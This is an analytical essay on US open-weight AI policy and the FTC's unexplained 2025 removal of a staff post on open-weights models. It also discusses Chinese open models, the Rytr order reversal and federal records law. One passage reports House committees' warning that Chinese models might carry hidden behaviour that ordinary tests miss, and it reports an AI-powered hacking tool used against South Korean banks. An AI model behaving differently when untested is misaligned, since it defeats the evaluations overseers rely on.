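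By the NTIA's method, this is a much stronger case than anything in its 2024 report. Anthropic had withheld a comparable closed model from the public, and the new model went beyond the open weights already available. Policymakers had about five months to prepare for this ability, hardly enough time to pass a law. However, the comparison with Mythos Preview comes from an American competitor of Zhipu, and the federal ranking does not confirm that the two models were equal because it covers only open models.

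The committees also pointed to an actual attack in late September and early October, when someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports the committees cited, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack shows that criminals can do serious damage with cheap AI, but the attacker may not have needed downloadable weights, because DeepSeek also offers its models through an API.

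China's lead in open weights is an argument for a different kind of control. By October 2026, Chinese laboratories were the "global default" for open-weight AI, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The House committees compared this to the spread of Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace. They argued that a model would be even harder to remove, because companies could rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They also warned that Chinese models might behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

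The comparison with Huawei overstates one danger, because a company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers does not have to send data to China, and the developer cannot switch the model off. Hidden behavior is a fair concern, but better testing would address it more directly than a ban. The committees' evidence on business terms is more persuasive. Some Chinese developers had introduced licenses requiring large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing had reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

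None of this makes a simple case for restricting American weights, because US rules on American releases would not have stopped Zhipu and could leave companies even more dependent on Chinese models. The NTIA had written in 2024 that the risks would persist if other capable countries did not impose similar limits. The House report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", and the others include tracking which models companies use, sharing information about threats and penalizing the illicit copying of American models. The Manhattan Institute proposed a legal safe harbor for American open weights. On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

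The argument for controls is stronger for an American model well ahead of every available open model. Releasing it would give attackers something they could not get from Zhipu, and a US rule could prevent that. A test before release could identify such a model, but under the reported exemption, the government would not ask for a test.

### Which of these concerns the FTC post covered

The surviving passages of the FTC post cover the economic side of the 2026 dispute, on which the staff largely agreed with the July letter's signatories. The post's warning about "other harmful uses" is broad enough to include the attacks on South Korean banks, but the surviving passages do not discuss attacks on that scale. They also do not mention weapons, China or the difficulty of recalling weights after release.

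Khan's warning about companies that start open and later restrict access is more relevant to the Chinese licenses than anything that survives from the post. Khan had American technology companies in mind, but a start-up that builds on a Chinese model faces the same risk, because the developer could change the license terms for its next release.

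## The removal of the post in 2025

The FTC removed the staff post about six weeks after the White House endorsed open weights in its AI Action Plan. Earlier in 2025, the agency had taken down much more material from another part of its website, and the press often treats the two removals as one event.

### From March to October 2025

In March, the FTC removed four years of posts from its business blog, where its staff explain how companies can comply with consumer protection law. Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration* reported that more than 300 posts were gone and that the blog had none from between December 21, 2020, and March 7, 2025. The FTC seems to have chosen the posts by date, since the gap covered every subject and extended into the first weeks of Ferguson's own chairmanship. Gizmodo's *Trump’s FTC Deletes Blogs Critical of Amazon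 and Microsoft* described the posts as critical of technology companies, and many of them were.

Some of the removed posts later reappeared. On April 28, Hughes (2025) reported in *US FTC's guidance reappearing on website, COPPA enforcement emerges as priority* that eight posts on children's privacy were online again, as was guidance on health data breaches, data sharing by cars and cybersecurity at financial companies. A post about Amazon's use of recordings from Alexa speakers and Ring cameras, which journalists had singled out in March, was back on the FTC website by January 2026, with readers' comments from June 2023.

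The open-weights post was on the Office of Technology's blog, which the March removal did not affect. Copies of the FTC blog's index from June 1 and July 19, 2025, still list it. The post was probably online on those dates, but this is not certain because a title can remain in an index after the post is removed. For example, the FTC reportedly removed *Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI* (2023) in August 2025, but a November 14 copy of one index still includes its title and opening lines.

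The best evidence for the date of the removal comes from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The technology magazine WIRED, which first reported the removal on October 20, used the archive to show that by September 1 the post's address redirected to the Office of Technology's page. The archive saves pages only at intervals, so the FTC may have made the change a little earlier. WIRED also had two sources for the removal.

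Two other AI posts had disappeared in August, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, which relayed WIRED's findings. One was the 2023 post on consumers' concerns, which summarized complaints sent to the agency. Inside Privacy's *FTC Publishes Blog Post Summarizing Consumer Concerns with AI Systems* noted that the staff had not investigated whether the complaints reflected what AI companies did. The other, *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm*, from January 2025, urged companies to protect the public "before their tools become a future FTC case study". A copy of this post survives on a website of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts.

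The FTC did not comment to WIRED. Gizmodo received an automatic reply from an FTC spokesperson who was away because of the government shutdown, and Khan's spokesperson declined to comment. The shutdown may explain why the FTC did not answer that week, but the shutdown ended in November 2025 and the agency has still not given a reason for removing the post.

Some coverage misdescribed the post. Gizmodo wrote that Khan's staff had "made the case that AI models should be open source", but the staff were more cautious and had avoided the term "open source". In *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting*, Jung had introduced the post to the commissioners as being about both "benefits and risks". Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* presented the removals as a purge of warnings about AI. It named the two posts on consumer harm but left out the one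 on open weights, which did not fit that account because it was largely favorable to the technology.

### What stayed online

The FTC removed very little else from the technology blog. The table compares index pages from June 2025 with FTC pages from February and May 2026.

| Post | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI* | Listed | Missing |
| *On Open-Weights Foundation Models* | Listed | Missing |
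| *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* | Listed | Missing |
| *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns* | Listed | Listed |
| *Preventing the Harms of AI-enabled Voice Cloning* | Listed | Listed |
| *Data and Models: A Quote Book from the Tech Summit on AI* | Listed | Listed |
| *Surveillance Pricing Update & The Work Ahead* | Listed | Listed |

By August 2026, the index for July 2024 listed only one post, the FTC's *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024). The open-weights post was also missing from the FTC blog's main index on December 2, 2026. That index had 45 posts, the newest from January 2025, just before Ferguson became chairman. Under Ferguson, the agency has apparently stopped adding to the blog but has left nearly all of it in place.

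The blog still has staff posts promoting two projects that Ferguson opposed as a commissioner. He dissented from the release of staff research on surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to set prices for individual customers, and dissented in part from a staff report on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. An FTC list of official statements from August 2026 includes both dissents and the agency's summary of its technology work up to January 2025, which describes the open-weights post. Khan's speech to start-ups, which went further than the surviving parts of the post, reportedly also stayed online.

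### Did the FTC change its mind about open weights?

Nobody has shown who ordered the removal or why. It is unclear whether Ferguson knew about it. There is little evidence of a new policy on open weights, though that would be the simplest explanation.

The rest of the administration supported open weights, as the AI Action Plan and antitrust chief Gail Slater's speech showed. Douglas Farrar, a former FTC spokesman under Khan, told WIRED that the removal clashed with White House policy. Farrar was not neutral, but he was right about this. If the FTC had wanted to warn developers off open weights, it would have contradicted the president's published plan without telling anyone.

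The posts that stayed up also count against this explanation. *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns* (2023) discusses open-source AI and warns about companies that start out open and later become closed. An official who objected to the agency's views on openness would have had reason to remove that post too.

Ferguson showed no hostility to open models in his later remarks. At a conference in Aspen in August 2026, he called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He pointed to the almost weekly release of new models and said the cost of building a competitive one appeared to be falling. He was more worried that companies with monopolies over chips, energy or construction would squeeze AI developers, or that a company would buy control of a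 bottleneck.

Someone with this view might see less need for the FTC to promote open weights, since Khan had valued them partly as a check on the largest developers. That might explain why the agency published nothing new on the subject, but it is a weak reason to delete an old post. Ferguson also made these remarks almost a year after the removal, by which time the market had changed considerably. His concern about chips resembles the 2023 staff post's concern about a few firms controlling the inputs to AI.

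### The Rytr order and Ferguson's approach to AI

There is better evidence that Ferguson's FTC rejected Khan's approach to AI more generally. The clearest example is the case of Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* describes the case in detail.

Rytr could generate more than 40 kinds of writing, including emails, advertisements and customer reviews. The FTC's 2024 complaint concerned the review feature, which could produce an unlimited number of realistic reviews from very little input. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The Commission argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive others. It also called the feature unfair because its "likely only use" was to create fake reviews. In December 2024, Rytr accepted a consent order, a binding settlement that barred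 it from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, then the two Republican commissioners, dissented. Ferguson objected to treating an AI tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud". Holyoak argued that an unfairness case needed proof of harm, and that saving people the effort of writing a review was a benefit.

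Their view prevailed in December 2025, when Ferguson and Mark Meador, by then the only commissioners, set the Rytr order aside with the company's consent. Under the AI Action Plan, the FTC was to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The commissioners found that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr made deceptive statements, that its tool was inherently deceptive, or that the company knew or had reason to know about customers' fraud. They also found that the complaint lacked adequate evidence that consumers were injured or likely to be. According to Hogan Lovells, the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, and nearly always to modify an order rather than cancel it.

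The FTC still opposed fake reviews, and it sent warning letters about reviews to ten companies on the day of the reversal. But it abandoned the idea that a company could be liable for selling a tool with legitimate uses because some customers might misuse it. Proskauer's *FTC Focus* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the agency's work, in which the Commission kept bringing cases but dropped legal theories it considered too ambitious.

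Ferguson told the Senate Commerce Committee on April 15, 2026, that broad, early regulation like the European Union's would kill innovation, and that the FTC must not become the "general all-purpose AI regulator" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). He also promised to use existing powers against deceptive claims about AI and fraud committed with it (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). In Aspen, he contrasted this approach with that of the previous FTC, which he accused of pursuing AI products simply because they had a "potentially illegal" use.

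This approach fits the two August removals well. *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* told companies to prevent harm both before and after releasing a product, and warned that the FTC could bring a case against those that did not. The 2023 post publicized complaints that the staff had not checked, which is hard to reconcile with Holyoak's demand for proof. The timing also fits, because both posts disappeared soon after the White House told the FTC to review its past AI cases.

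The open-weights post fits less well. Its surviving passages mention scams but contain no threat of liability for developers. The Rytr reversal even helps companies that release weights, because anyone can use a downloaded model for fraud, and a developer would have reason to fear a rule that held toolmakers liable for possible misuse. Khan's FTC might never have applied the Rytr theory to a general-purpose model, which has many lawful uses, but Ferguson's FTC has made such a case much less likely.

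### A clear-out that ignored content

The FTC might also have removed the post without considering what it said. The March removal shows that the agency was willing to take down hundreds of posts at once and review them later. But removing posts by date or author would have taken down most of the technology blog, and only a few posts disappeared. Removing every post with "AI" in its title would also have taken down the posts on voice cloning and competition.

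A hasty review of individual posts is more plausible. An employee looking for Khan-era statements about AI risks could have flagged this one because it discussed harmful uses, without noticing that the White House agreed with most of it. This would explain why only some posts were removed and why the removal conflicted with the Action Plan. But it is a guess, and it does not explain why the reviewer left up several posts that seem more objectionable from Ferguson's point of view. Internal emails could settle the matter if someone obtained them through a Freedom of Information Act request.

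The lack of an announcement fits minor housekeeping better than a change of policy, because Ferguson had publicized other changes to the website. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Chair Says DEI Is Over at the FTC* reports that when he ended the agency's diversity programs, he issued a statement that gave his reasons and mentioned the related web pages.

### The objection under records law

According to Common Dreams, an unnamed FTC source told WIRED that removing Khan-era posts raised "serious compliance concerns" under the Federal Records Act and the Open Government Data Act. Neither law clearly forbids an agency from taking down a blog post.

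The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve their records, but not to keep every record on a public website. It defines a record broadly, as information that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and that is worth keeping as evidence of its policies, decisions or activities. The staff post, which was published on an official blog, almost certainly qualifies. An agency may destroy a record only under rules approved by the National Archives, and its head must guard against unauthorized loss. The FTC could lawfully remove the post from view if it kept the record for as long as those rules require.

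No evidence has emerged that the FTC destroyed its copy of the open-weights post. The Alexa post returned with its old comments, which suggests that the agency had hidden at least some of the March posts and kept the originals. Nobody outside the FTC has confirmed that it kept the original of the open-weights post. A copy in the Wayback Machine would not satisfy the agency's own duty to preserve the record.

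The Open Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019, requires agencies to keep an inventory of their data and to publish much of it in formats that computers can process. It covers "data assets", meaning collections of data such as the FTC's statistics on fraud complaints. A short essay is not obviously one, so this part of the objection looks weak.

Critics have a more direct argument under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to give adequate notice before they end "significant information dissemination products". The FTC gave no notice of the open-weights removal, but a court might well decide that one nonbinding staff post was not significant. The argument is stronger for the March removal, which took down four years of advice that companies used to comply with the law.

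Under President Biden, FTC leaders had instead kept older posts online even when they disagreed with them, and put warning labels on some, according to WIRED. Gizmodo adds that they feared deletion might violate the two records laws. They may have been more cautious than the law required, but a label has the practical advantage of showing companies both what the agency once said and that it no longer agrees. TechFreedom's *FTC Open Meeting August 1 2024* (2024) cites the open-weights post by its original address. A reader who followed that footnote after September 1, 2025, would have been redirected to a general page about the Office of Technology, with neither the post nor any sign that the agency no longer agreed with it.
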